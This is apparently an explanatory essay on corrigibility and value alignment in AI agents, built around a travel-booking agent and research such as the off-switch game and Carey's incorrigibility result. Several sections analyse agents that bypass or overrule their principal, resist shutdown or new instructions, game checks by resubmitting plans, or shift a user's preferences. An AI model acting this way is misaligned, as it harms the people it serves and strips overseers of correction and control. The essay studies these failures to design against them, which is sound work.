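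In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. The robot doesn't know *U*, but its aim is to make the result as good for her as possible. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans and wait. If it waits, she either lets it continue or switches it off, which is worth 0. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets it continue. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between what it expects from waiting and what it expects from the better of the other two moves:

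Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose she lets the robot continue exactly when the action is good for her. Waiting then blocks every harmful action and no useful one, so Δ can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If Dana's agent expects a booking to be worth €20 to her, with a standard deviation of €40, letting her decide adds about €7.90 on average. With a standard deviation of €20, it adds only about €1.70. The $2.80 in the train example is also a value of Δ, with the bus in place of the off switch.

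People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a version that allows for them. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her chance of approving rises as the action becomes better for her. The first term is what the robot gains from her judgement, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If Dana approved bookings by tossing a coin, π′(U) would be zero and Δ would be −€10 in the €20 example, so an agent acting in her interest would bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it can already determine what to do and the toddler's decision would contain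 little information.

That conclusion makes sense for toddlers, but the same reasoning applies to any adult the agent considers unreliable. An agent that is certain what Dana wants will let her decide only if it expects her to make no mistakes. If its certainty is unfounded, it will overrule her when she is right.

Developers can't avoid this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many possible actions, because it couldn't tell which one to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need for a balance between being too sure to defer and deferring so often that the agent is inefficient.

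The result depends on several assumptions. The agent must be trying to maximise value for the person, and it must describe its plan honestly and then follow it. The game involves a single decision, waiting loses no value, and the person's choice is the only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Dana's agent could similarly book first and search her email for signs of disapproval afterwards. The theorem is a good reason to build agents that are uncertain about their goals, but we can't use it to predict how a language model will behave, because nobody has shown that such a model maximises anyone's expected utility.

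### What the agent can suggest

When the agent does raise a concern, it should usually propose something. Most of its proposals will belong to one of five types.

| Course correction | When it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change the action | One step conflicts with the representation | Fly home on Thursday evening, because the Friday flight lands too late to open the clinic |
| Narrow the scope | The agent is sure about only part of the task | Book the flight and leave the hotel to Dana |
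| Revise the plan | Each step is acceptable but the combination isn't | Travel to Vienna without the €45 suitcase, which brings the trip down from €415 to €370 |
| Query the instruction | The words fit several different bookings | Ask whether "near the conference" includes a hotel 20 minutes away by tram |
| Point out a conflict | The request works against the principal's own stated aim | Tell Dana that the supplier visit she has asked for falls on a day when nobody else can see her patients |

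Narrowing the scope of an action is probably the easiest correction to overlook. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly, because users then have less to undo.

A query works better if it contains a specific interpretation. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, a user in New York asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent proposes a route between two particular airports, for less than $400 and between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., rather than asking what she means by "convenient." She replies that a more distant airport is fine if it saves at least $100. She might not have thought of that trade-off until she saw a proposal that ignored it.

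Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training models whose one overriding goal is to keep the principal able to understand, direct and correct them. If told to "maximize company profits", such a model would first ask over what period and within what limits. It would also ask for advice before any ambiguous or hard-to-reverse step. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no results, but its small examples can help decide what to do when the principal isn't available.

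In one example, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. Someone may have left it open on purpose, but they can easily reopen it, whereas nobody can save spoiled food. So the agent closes the door and tells the principal. Dana's record doesn't specify how long to wait for her answer while a fare is rising. The same reasoning suggests the agent should buy a refundable ticket, which she can cancel, and tell her immediately.

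In another example, the principal tells the agent to throw away everything in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the agent replaced the instruction with its own idea of a good outcome. Most people would probably approve of the donation, but the agent could have suggested it first. A course correction is only a proposal until the principal accepts it, unless she has given the agent authority to make that kind of change.

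### Do what I mean and check

Some alignment researchers combine these ideas in a design called "do what I mean and check". The agent tries to carry out instructions as the principal meant them, rather than work out what would be best for her more generally. It chooses the most likely meaning, predicts the main effects of acting on it, and confirms with her before doing anything with large or lasting consequences.

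Suppose Dana writes, "Cut our travel costs by a fifth." The agent finds it could do this by moving most of her departures to Sundays. Before rebooking her trips, it tells her the plan would take up nine Sundays and asks whether that is acceptable. If she says no, they both learn that the instruction had a limit she hadn't mentioned.

Supporters think this is easier to build than an agent with the right values, because language models already understand most ordinary instructions and people can correct misunderstandings along the way. This is plausible for an agent that books flights, where Dana can recognise a bad plan, but less so when plans are too complicated for the principal to assess.

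An agent whose goal is to complete its current instruction has a reason to resist a new one, because switching would leave the task unfinished. Developers could tell it that accepting new instructions matters more than completing old ones, but it might then resist shutting down, because it can't accept instructions once it is off. They could rank the shutdown command above both, but a trained model might not reliably follow that ranking, especially if its training also rewarded solving hard problems and refusing harmful requests.

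It can also be unclear whose instructions count. Dana may be on a plane when her business partner tells the agent to cancel the hotel, or someone may imitate her well enough to fool it. Attackers who know how to get around a model's training may not need to imitate her. An agent that remembers its own conclusions about what instructions mean can gradually change its behaviour without anyone retraining it. If it concludes from one busy week that "check with me" only applies to expensive trips, it may ask less often from then on.

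Finally, the check establishes only that the plan is what Dana meant. If what she meant was a bad idea, she will confirm it.

### Warning the principal about her own choice

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which the research organisation calls a rough research note, describes a "guardian angel" tool. It would run alongside a person's email, documents and messages and warn them when they seemed about to do something they might seriously regret. One set of classifiers would look for financial, legal, privacy and other risks, and another for signs that the person was tired, rushed or upset.

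The response would depend on how serious the problem was. The tool could do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning with its reasons. With the user's agreement, it could also alert someone they trust. It would offer alternatives that the user could accept with one click, such as postponing the decision or asking for a second opinion.

Suppose Dana finishes work at eleven at night and tells her agent to book the dawn flight home from her next conference because it is €60 cheaper than the evening flight. Her record contains the sentence "When I'm tired I wish I had paid more." The agent could show her that sentence next to the price of the evening flight, with a button to postpone the decision until morning. If she still wants the dawn flight, the agent books it.

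Here the warning relies on something Dana wrote herself. It would be more questionable if the agent had only inferred from her typing that she was in no state to choose. Forethought notes that people could find such a tool paternalistic, and that closely related tools could manipulate or restrict people instead of informing them. A tool that repeated its warning until Dana gave in would in effect make the decision for her.

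Forethought wants these tools to serve what people endorse later instead of their impulses at the time. But if a warning persuades Dana to take the evening flight, she never finds out how tired the dawn flight would have made her, so her later satisfaction can't prove that the warning was right. Comparing similar trips with and without warnings would be better evidence, but one person may not travel enough for a clear result. Forethought also expects that guardian angels will have to be very reliable before people tolerate them, since a tool that keeps warning about harmless choices is annoying.

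### How a correction changes the model

After Dana accepts, rejects or changes a proposal, the software has to work out what her response implies for future trips. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, studied this problem with robots that people correct by hand. For example, a robot carries a mug across a table, and a person pushes its arm down so that the mug won't break if it falls. Conventional robots give way to the push and then return to their original path, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong.

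1. The robot plans a path that scores best under its current weights for a list of features, such as the mug's height and its distance from the person.
2. The person pushes the arm. The software extends the effect of this brief push smoothly along the path, and treats the result as the path she wanted.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and changes the weights in the direction of her correction.
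4. It plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

With θ for the weights and Φ for the total features of a path, the third step is:

θ_new = θ_old + α × [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path)]

The formula approximates a Bayesian calculation in which the person's corrections are roughly the best ones for her, but she prefers to push as little as possible. The number α sets how far a single correction moves the weights.

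The same rule can update the value that Dana's agent assigns to her time. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent starts with weights of −5 per $100 and −1 per hour, so an hour is worth $20. It proposes the five-hour bus for $100, and Dana changes this to the three-hour train for $200. Her correction adds one unit of $100 and removes two hours.

| | Weight per $100 | Weight per hour | Value of an hour | Next proposal |
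|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | −5 | −1 | $20 | Bus |
| After one correction | −4.5 | −2 | $44 | Bus |
| After two corrections | −4 | −3 | $75 | Train |

Dana has to correct the agent twice before it proposes the train. If α were 1, one correction would be enough, but the agent would also change its proposal after a correction she made for a temporary reason, such as a sore back.

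Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with a robotic arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, staying close to a table and avoiding a laptop. The robot started each task with the wrong objective. Participants spent significantly less effort and time pushing the robot when it learned from their pushes than when it returned to its original path. However, the researchers had chosen the correct behaviour and shown it to the participants, so the experiment tested whether people could convey a goal they had been given, which may be clearer to them than their own wishes.

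Updating the weights, and not just the path, has the advantage of carrying the correction over to similar cases. In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot that has learned to stay closer to one table will also stay closer to a second. The paper also stresses that people are imperfect teachers and that learning methods should allow for this. Dana's correction could affect her trips to Berlin as well as to Hamburg, whether or not she meant it to.

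The method stores only the most likely weights, not a probability for each possibility, so Dana's agent can't distinguish a firm estimate of $44 from a guess. The method also plans as if the true weights will soon be known, so it never chooses an action, such as asking a question, in order to learn more. To calculate the value of a question, the agent would have to store the probabilities too.

The list of features is also fixed. If Dana rejects a hotel because it is noisy and the list doesn't include noise, the software may attribute the rejection to the price. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) test a way to reduce such unintended learning in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. People can also correct an agent by changing the environment instead of responding directly to a proposal, which is the subject of *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026).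 For example, Dana might block out Friday morning in her calendar without replying to the agent.

The agent also needs to decide which future cases each update covers. In Long and Chilton's example, if the agent saves the New York traveller's remark about the $100 airport saving and she keeps accepting its proposals, the trade-off can become permanent, even when a short journey to the airport has become more important to her. They suggest that the agent ask whether to keep the trade-off for future trips. When Dana's colleague opens the clinic one Friday, the agent could record the arrangement for that date only. It could then wait to ask about other Fridays until a booking depends on the answer, which avoids an unnecessary question without risking a booking on a day when the clinic is locked.

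### When approval becomes automatic

All of this assumes that Dana reads what the agent sends her. Long and Chilton expect people to adapt to an agent that has performed well, and they worry that trust can grow faster than the agent's reliability. After several good bookings, a user may check only the summary, or assume that the agent remembers preferences it never saved. They argue this from examples and earlier theory and report no measurements of how often people approve without reading. They want designers to attend to five matters, abbreviated as SPEAR: how people specify what they want, the process by which an agent decides when to act or ask, how people evaluate the result, how the agent adapts to them, and how they recalibrate their trust in it.

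If Dana approves everything, both terms of Δ in the off-switch calculation are zero, because her chance of approving no longer rises with the quality of the booking and she never overrules the agent. Her approval then adds nothing to the outcome, but each message still takes €5 worth of her attention.

Partial inattention is harder to notice. Suppose a check flags 25 of 200 bookings, and 15 of those 25 really conflict with her intent. If she reads every message carefully, she rejects those 15 and approves the 10 false alarms, an approval rate of 40 per cent. If she reads only one in three carefully and approves the rest at a glance, she rejects about 5, and her approval rate is 80 per cent. A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the check was too strict and make it less sensitive. The developer could first look at how long she spends on each message, or have someone review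 a sample of the bookings she approved.

Approvals given without thought can also corrupt the representation. An agent that assumes a β of 0.05 will treat one approval of the train as strong evidence that Dana's time is worth $80 an hour. If she tapped "approve" without looking, the approval was no evidence, but the agent will still have less reason to ask next time. It would be safer to give quick approvals little weight and learn mainly from cases where she compares options or changes something.

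Better messages would help too. Long and Chilton compare "Your flight is confirmed" with a message that gives the price and adds that the flight arrives 30 minutes after the user's deadline. Dana can assess the second message in a few seconds, particularly if it comes with a button to find an earlier flight. But trivial questions aren't worth asking even when they're clear, so it would be better for her to delegate many categories of small decisions entirely.

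### Which decisions to hand over

Suppose the agent is wrong about one booking in 25 and asking costs €5. If it doesn't ask, the expected loss is 4 per cent of what a mistake would cost, so asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than €125. For a ticket that Dana can cancel for €15, the expected loss is 60 cents, and she should let the agent book without asking. For a non-refundable ticket worth €900, it is €36, and she should want to see the booking first.

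*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* shows that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, but it also provides a framework for these narrower permissions. Whether to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and what options it has (its reach). The principal compares the outcomes she can expect across the decisions she would face herself with those she can expect across the decisions the agent would face.

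Over a limited range, it can make sense to delegate to an adviser you sometimes disagree with. In one of the paper's examples, a woman who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely will be offered a bet on it at a price she doesn't yet know. Her adviser is excellent but timid, and gives rain a 60 per cent chance whenever it is going to rain and 40 per cent whenever it isn't. If a ticket that pays €1 for rain costs 90 cents, the adviser will turn it down even when rain is coming, although she would buy it if she knew what the adviser's 60 per cent meant. She still does at least as well by letting the adviser decide, whatever the price, because on her own she would have only her 50 per cent estimate to go on.

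Access to more options can matter as much as better judgement. In a second example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, and both open a box only if they expect its contents to be worth zero points or more. Alice has access to three boxes, which can contain losses. Bob can open the same three and two more that contain only gains. If every box is equally likely to come up, Alice gets 0.67 points on average and Bob gets 1.9. Alice would still benefit from delegating to Bob if he kept one point each time.

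Dana's agent has this kind of advantage when it finds a good connection through an airport she has never considered. The same search also finds itineraries that would have her sleep in an airport. An agent with access to the clinic's bank account could make much larger mistakes than one that can only buy refundable tickets. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* acknowledges that reach can make delegation worse as well as better.

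Dana can't observe the agent's accuracy, values and reach as precisely as the framework requires, but she can limit a permission to the kinds of decisions the agent has already made well. If the agent has made two mistakes in booking 50 refundable tickets, that is reasonable evidence about how it will book the next refundable ticket. It is much weaker evidence about non-refundable tickets, because the agent may have taken risks that were acceptable only while Dana could cancel.

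## When the representation leaves out what a person values

Dana is going back to the conference city, three hours from home by train. On her last trip she took the $200 train instead of the $100 bus, and her agent concluded that an hour of her time was probably worth $80. This time she could also take a $150 evening flight home, which takes two hours and lands at 22:00. The table shows the fare plus the value of her travel time under each of the agent's two hypotheses.

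| | If an hour is worth $20 | If an hour is worth $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | $190 | $310 |
| Train | $260 | $440 |
| Bus | $200 | $500 |

The flight is cheaper and faster than the train, so it ranks higher under every hypothesis in the agent's model. It also fits the budget and gets Dana home before the clinic opens, so the alignment check passes. Asking her has zero value under the model, because no answer it allows for would change the booking.

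Dana had actually taken the train because it got in at seven, in time for her children's bedtime at eight. The bus would have got in at nine. The agent's model includes fares and hours but not bedtime, so the agent attributed her choice to the shorter journey. Suppose an hour is worth only $20 to her, and missing bedtime is as bad as losing $150. The train then costs her $260 in total, the flight $340 and the bus $350. The agent expects the flight to save her about $127 compared with the train, but it leaves her $80 worse off.

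More uncertainty within the model wouldn't help. The agent could consider a thousand values for an hour of Dana's time, or assume a lower β, and it would still rank the flight above the train. This differs from the identifiability problem because the true reward function isn't among the candidates. Spreading probability over a set of hypotheses protects an agent against picking the wrong one, but not against anything that all of them leave out.

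### What optimisation does to an omitted value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when leaving out something a person values leads to a very large loss. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually an agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The person gives the agent a proxy, a reward function that covers only some of the attributes.

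Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. If revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, the total is 17.6. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to 20 when all four values are 5. If the service keeps optimising the proxy, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

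The theorem gives general conditions for this kind of decline. The agent must keep optimising until the proxy approaches its highest possible value or grows without limit. For any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the agent will eventually push the person's utility below any given level.

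1. Choose any level of utility, *u*. Of all the possible states worth at least *u* to the person, take the one with the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists.
2. Starting from that state, reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This raises the proxy score.
3. No state worth at least *u* has a score this high, so the new state must be worth less than *u*.
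4. An agent that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the same score, and the person's utility will then be below *u*.

The argument doesn't depend on which attributes the proxy omits or how the agent optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness can follow from diminishing returns. For example, the fifth time Dana saves $50 in a month matters less to her than the first, while the fifth missed bedtime probably matters more than the first.

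However, the theorem describes the end state of optimisation, and Dana's agent is far from it. The agent books two or three trips a month from published timetables, so it can make her miss at most two or three bedtimes a month. The theorem is a stronger warning about agents that control many of the things a person cares about and can keep changing them for a long time.

A representation can also go wrong by including something the person values only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives roughly this example. A goal is worth 20 points, but an agent that reaches it must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A stepping stone on the way to the goal is worth nothing in itself. If the reward function mistakenly gives the stepping stone one point, the agent can earn more by staying there permanently than by reaching the goal.

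Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. Dana's agent would then look only for cheaper ways to get her home at the usual time. But it would have to hold constant things that nobody has listed. It could approximate this by treating any unusual value in its data as a reason for caution, as inverse reward design does with worst-case planning. If nearly all of Dana's recent trips got her home before eight, an arrival at 22:00 would prompt a question. A new airline or a different station would also prompt one, so this caution would take some of her attention.

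Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most to her for the resources they use. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so serves the proxy, and if it changes the world slowly compared with how often she steps in. If it can waste resources freely, the worst case is so bad that she does best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining both approaches can reach the best possible state. This is a good reason to review Dana's record often and introduce new kinds of bookings slowly. But the proof assumes that the person knows which of her values need attention, and Dana might find out only after several missed bedtimes.

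### When a check becomes a target

An omission usually does less harm in a check than in a goal, because a check that omits bedtime may let a late flight through but doesn't lead the agent to search for one. The difference shrinks if the agent can keep resubmitting plans. If a check catches 95 per cent of bad plans and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 20 bad variants has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

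Training can have this effect even if the agent submits each plan only once. If developers reward an agent for passing the check, training will favour whatever passes, including plans that exploit the check's mistakes. Developers can also cause this effect when they choose between agents by hand. If they compare ten versions of a booking agent and keep the one that finds the cheapest flights while passing every check, they may well choose the one that books late flights.

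After rejecting a plan twice, the software could send it to Dana instead of accepting a twentieth variant. Developers could also keep one check out of training and use it only to test the finished agent. If the agent passes the training checks far more often than this one, they have reason to suspect it has learned to satisfy the checks rather than Dana. But if the held-out check also omits bedtime, it won't reveal the late flights.

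### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

Suppose Dana notices the flight and changes it to the train. With β at 0.05, the agent treats this as a mistake, since she should prefer the flight under both of its hypotheses. But the mistake is smaller if an hour is worth $20 to her than if it is worth $80, so the probability of $80 falls from 95 to 51 per cent. The agent has lowered its estimate of what her time is worth because of a correction about her children, and it will propose the flight again next time.

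*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a method meant to detect such cases by estimating β along with the reward function instead of fixing it in advance. If some hypothesis explains what a person does, her behaviour looks fairly careful under it and β is high. If β is low under every hypothesis, the list of hypotheses is probably missing something. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the correction to avoid learning the wrong lesson from it.

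Suppose Dana's agent assumes that β is either 0.05 or zero and initially considers the two equally likely. After she chooses the train over the bus and then over the flight, it gives zero a probability of 99 per cent. Taken literally, a β of zero means that she chooses at random, but the result could also mean that she cares about something the agent hasn't considered. The agent can't tell which from these two choices alone, so it should ask her.

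Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses about what people wanted covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right hypothesis with high confidence. The hypotheses didn't cover distance from the person, and when participants tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis.

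In a second study, 12 other people corrected the arm by pushing it. The software estimated β by comparing the effort of each push with the least effort that would have produced the same change in the features it represented. An inefficient push suggests that the person was trying to change something else. Estimated β was significantly higher when the correction concerned a represented feature (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

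The robot can use this estimate to limit how much it learns from each correction. The earlier update rule for physical corrections then becomes:

θ_new = θ_old + α × p × [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path)]

Here *p* is the probability that the robot's features can explain the correction. The robot learns as before when *p* is close to one, and hardly changes its weights when *p* is close to zero.

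The method fails when an omitted feature is correlated with one that the robot represents. In another version of the coffee task, the participants started from a different position, and some of the demonstrations that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that these demonstrations were about avoiding the laptop. Dana's first train journey misled her agent in the same way, because the train was both faster than the bus and early enough for bedtime. The agent had no evidence of its error until it booked a flight that was fast but late, and Dana noticed the booking and changed it.

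Once the agent suspects an omission, it can add hypotheses, perhaps suggested by a language model. For example, Dana might be willing to pay $20 to save an hour and $150 to avoid missing bedtime. Even if this hypothesis starts with a probability of only 1 per cent, her two choices raise it to 87 per cent. But she might have made the same choices because she dislikes flying and finds buses uncomfortable. The agent should ask whether she minds the flight or the arrival time before it saves either explanation.

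More hypotheses also make omissions harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot with a richer set of hypotheses can find one that explains almost any single correction, and that a robot that keeps expanding its set may overfit to the last few corrections. They suggest that more varied input would help, because eventually no single hypothesis would fit all of Dana's choices, even if each choice fit some hypothesis on its own.

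### An agent that ignores the correction

Detecting an omission is of little use if the agent overrules Dana anyway. Under its model, the flight is certainly better than the train, so the off-switch calculation implies that letting her decide can only lose value. An agent that acted on that calculation would book the flight again.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a mistake in an agent's model can remove its reason to accept correction (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which value the risky action has and tells the agent what to do. The agent's reward function has the correct form in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth a sign error turns −50 into 54.

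The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The true value is −50 in half of these cases, or 5 per cent overall, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so no strategy gives her a positive result on average. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the agent still prefers the action it believes is worth 54.

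The worked example involves a sign error, but Carey notes that an incorrect prior can have the same effect. Dana's agent has such a prior, because it assigns zero probability to her caring about bedtime.

If developers program the agent to shut down on command regardless of its calculations, the person can again do well by ordering the safe action and shutting the agent down if it disobeys, which gives her 0.9 on average. But a faulty agent will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. Rewarding the agent for shutting down isn't a good solution either, because a correctly working agent might then shut itself down for the reward.

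Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is good or bad that an agent sometimes ignores a shutdown command from someone likely to choose badly. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will respect shutdown if, among other conditions, the person doesn't ask for it unnecessarily and the agent knows everything the person bases the decision on. Dana's agent doesn't meet the second of these conditions because it knows nothing about her children's evening.

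An agent with an accurate model can do better by overruling a careless person, but an agent can't use a faulty model to establish that the model is accurate. Carey discusses a proposal in which the agent follows a person's suggestions for a trial period and acts alone only if it has predicted those suggestions well. This fails if the agent's categories are too coarse. Suppose Dana's agent records both the 17:00 and the 20:00 departures as "evening flight". Dana always takes the 17:00, so the agent predicts "evening flight" correctly every time, passes the trial and then books the 20:00.

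Carey therefore proposes a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify separately, and an agent with no incentive to remove or avoid it. For Dana, this could be a cancel button in the payment system that works whatever the agent believes about her time. It would have to cover every way the agent can pay, because blocking the clinic's card wouldn't stop an agent that also had access to her personal one. Dana would sometimes cancel a booking that was good for her, but at least for travel bookings, that is an acceptable drawback of a safeguard that still works when the model is wrong.

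### Values that change, or that the agent changes

An expiry or review date, like the one on Dana's school-run rule, deals with most values that change on their own, such as her wish to be home for bedtime. Changes that the agent causes are harder to deal with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change at every step, partly because of what the agent does. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him rate each further one at +100. An agent that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will show him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead.

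Dana's agent could do something similar with late flights. Suppose she rates a month of late returns at −10 compared with her usual trips, but after two months she stops minding and rates each later month at +5 because of the savings. Her ratings for the year add up to +30, so an agent that maximises them will book the late flights. By the values she started with, the year is worth −120.

Carroll and colleagues show that using only a person's initial values also has problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the agent learns his values, the agent will try to keep him that way even if he starts to change his mind. The agent can also still influence people under this objective. In an example based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, Derek wants above all to be a poet, so an agent serving that ambition encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the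 agent keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| What the agent aims to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | Rewards the agent for making her easier to please |
| Her final values | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Her initial values | Can prevent her from changing, or make her miserable later |
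| The values she would have had without the agent | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them, and can still reward influence |
| Her values at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Often leaves the agent with almost nothing it may do |
| Her immediate reaction to each action | Still rewards quick manipulation, such as clickbait, and limits what the agent can plan |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
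| All the values she might come to have, each of which must rate the agent as no worse than no agent | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues call the requirement in the last row unambiguous desirability. For every set of values θ that the person could come to have, it requires:

expected reward with the agent, judged by θ ≥ expected reward without the agent, judged by θ

The late flights fail this test because, by Dana's original values, they are worse than the trips she would have booked herself. A cheaper train that arrives at the usual time passes under both her old and her new values. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The test also requires a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without the agent, and that estimate gets harder to make the longer Dana relies on the agent.

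Review dates don't fully solve the problem, because someone whose values the agent has changed may sincerely confirm the new ones. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about periodically retraining a reward model. It would help to keep old versions of Dana's record and show her what she wrote a year ago, along with how many late flights the agent has booked since. She might still prefer the late flights, but she would know this history when she decided.

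### Values without a price

The calculations so far have put the cost of a missed bedtime at $150, a figure Dana might find absurd. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, because people form preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose. Before Dana books a train, she thinks about what she promised her children and what it means to be a good parent, and forms a preference about this particular trip rather than applying a set price for bedtime.

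This creates at least two problems for a reward function. First, some of a person's options may not be comparable the way numbers are. Suppose Dana can't decide between a conference that would help her patients and a week at home with her children. If the two were exactly equally good, a $10 discount on the conference would settle the matter, but it doesn't. Giving each option a single score forces a ranking she doesn't have.

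One alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list is to give values as intervals rather than single numbers. If a missed bedtime costs Dana between $50 and $300, the $190 flight costs her between $240 and $490 in total. The train, at $260, falls within that range, so the agent can't rank the two and has to leave the choice to her. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, the interval might not narrow with more data, because there may be no exact figure to discover.

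Second, some values concern a pattern over time. Dana may not mind missing one bedtime, but she never wants to miss two in a row. A reward that depends only on the current trip can't express this, because the same flight can be acceptable one evening and unacceptable the next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest formal languages that describe sequences of events. In a case this simple, software could just record whether she missed bedtime the night before.

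Defenders of reward functions can reply that a single score could capture most of this if each outcome were described in enough detail, including any broken promises. That may be true in principle when a person's preferences are complete and consistent, but somebody still has to think to include the promises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one thing against another. Dana is willing to trade money against travel time, so an estimate of what an hour is worth to her is still useful.

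For assistants with broader tasks, the paper proposes that the agent instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good human assistant who noticed that the flight landed three hours later than Dana usually gets home would probably mention it, even without knowing why she comes home early. That might have saved her bedtime plans without any representation of bedtime. But the standards will also have gaps, and people will disagree about them. The paper presents its proposals as a research agenda rather than a tested method.

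The critique is also weaker against alignment checks than against goals. Dana can protect bedtime just by writing "ask me before booking anything that gets me home after eight", without specifying how much bedtime is worth to her.

### Disputes over who the principal is

On Sunday afternoon, Dana adds that sentence to her record. On Thursday, at dinner with colleagues after the conference, she tells the agent to move her to the 22:00 flight and not to bother her with questions. What she says on Thursday conflicts with the instruction she added on Sunday.

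In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage follows the economist Thomas Schelling in treating such conflicts as a contest between a person's different selves. An agent that carries out every instruction sides with whichever self is giving the instructions. In one example, a chief financial officer has told an agent to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5 per cent. At 11 p.m. the same executive tells it to push such a renewal through. The agent logs the conflict and brings it up for a decision instead of complying or refusing.

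Schrage wants people to write a charter that specifies the agent's purpose, its limits, and when they may override or reconsider them. The charter has authority because they wrote it with time to think and at some distance from temptation. This is a sensible reason to give Dana's Sunday sentence some weight, but not to follow it automatically. On Thursday she may know something she didn't know on Sunday, such as that the children are staying with their grandparents. The agent could show her the sentence once and then do as she says. Schrage's working paper offers a conceptual argument and no evidence that people with charters make better decisions.

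Dana's trips affect other people too. Whenever the agent books a return that lands after the clinic opens, a colleague has to come in early. Even a perfect model of Dana could lead to bookings that suit her but burden the colleague. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. He includes developers, users, and the people a system affects among those whose interests may count. In predictive policing, for example, the communities that the system affects most are the least able to correct it.

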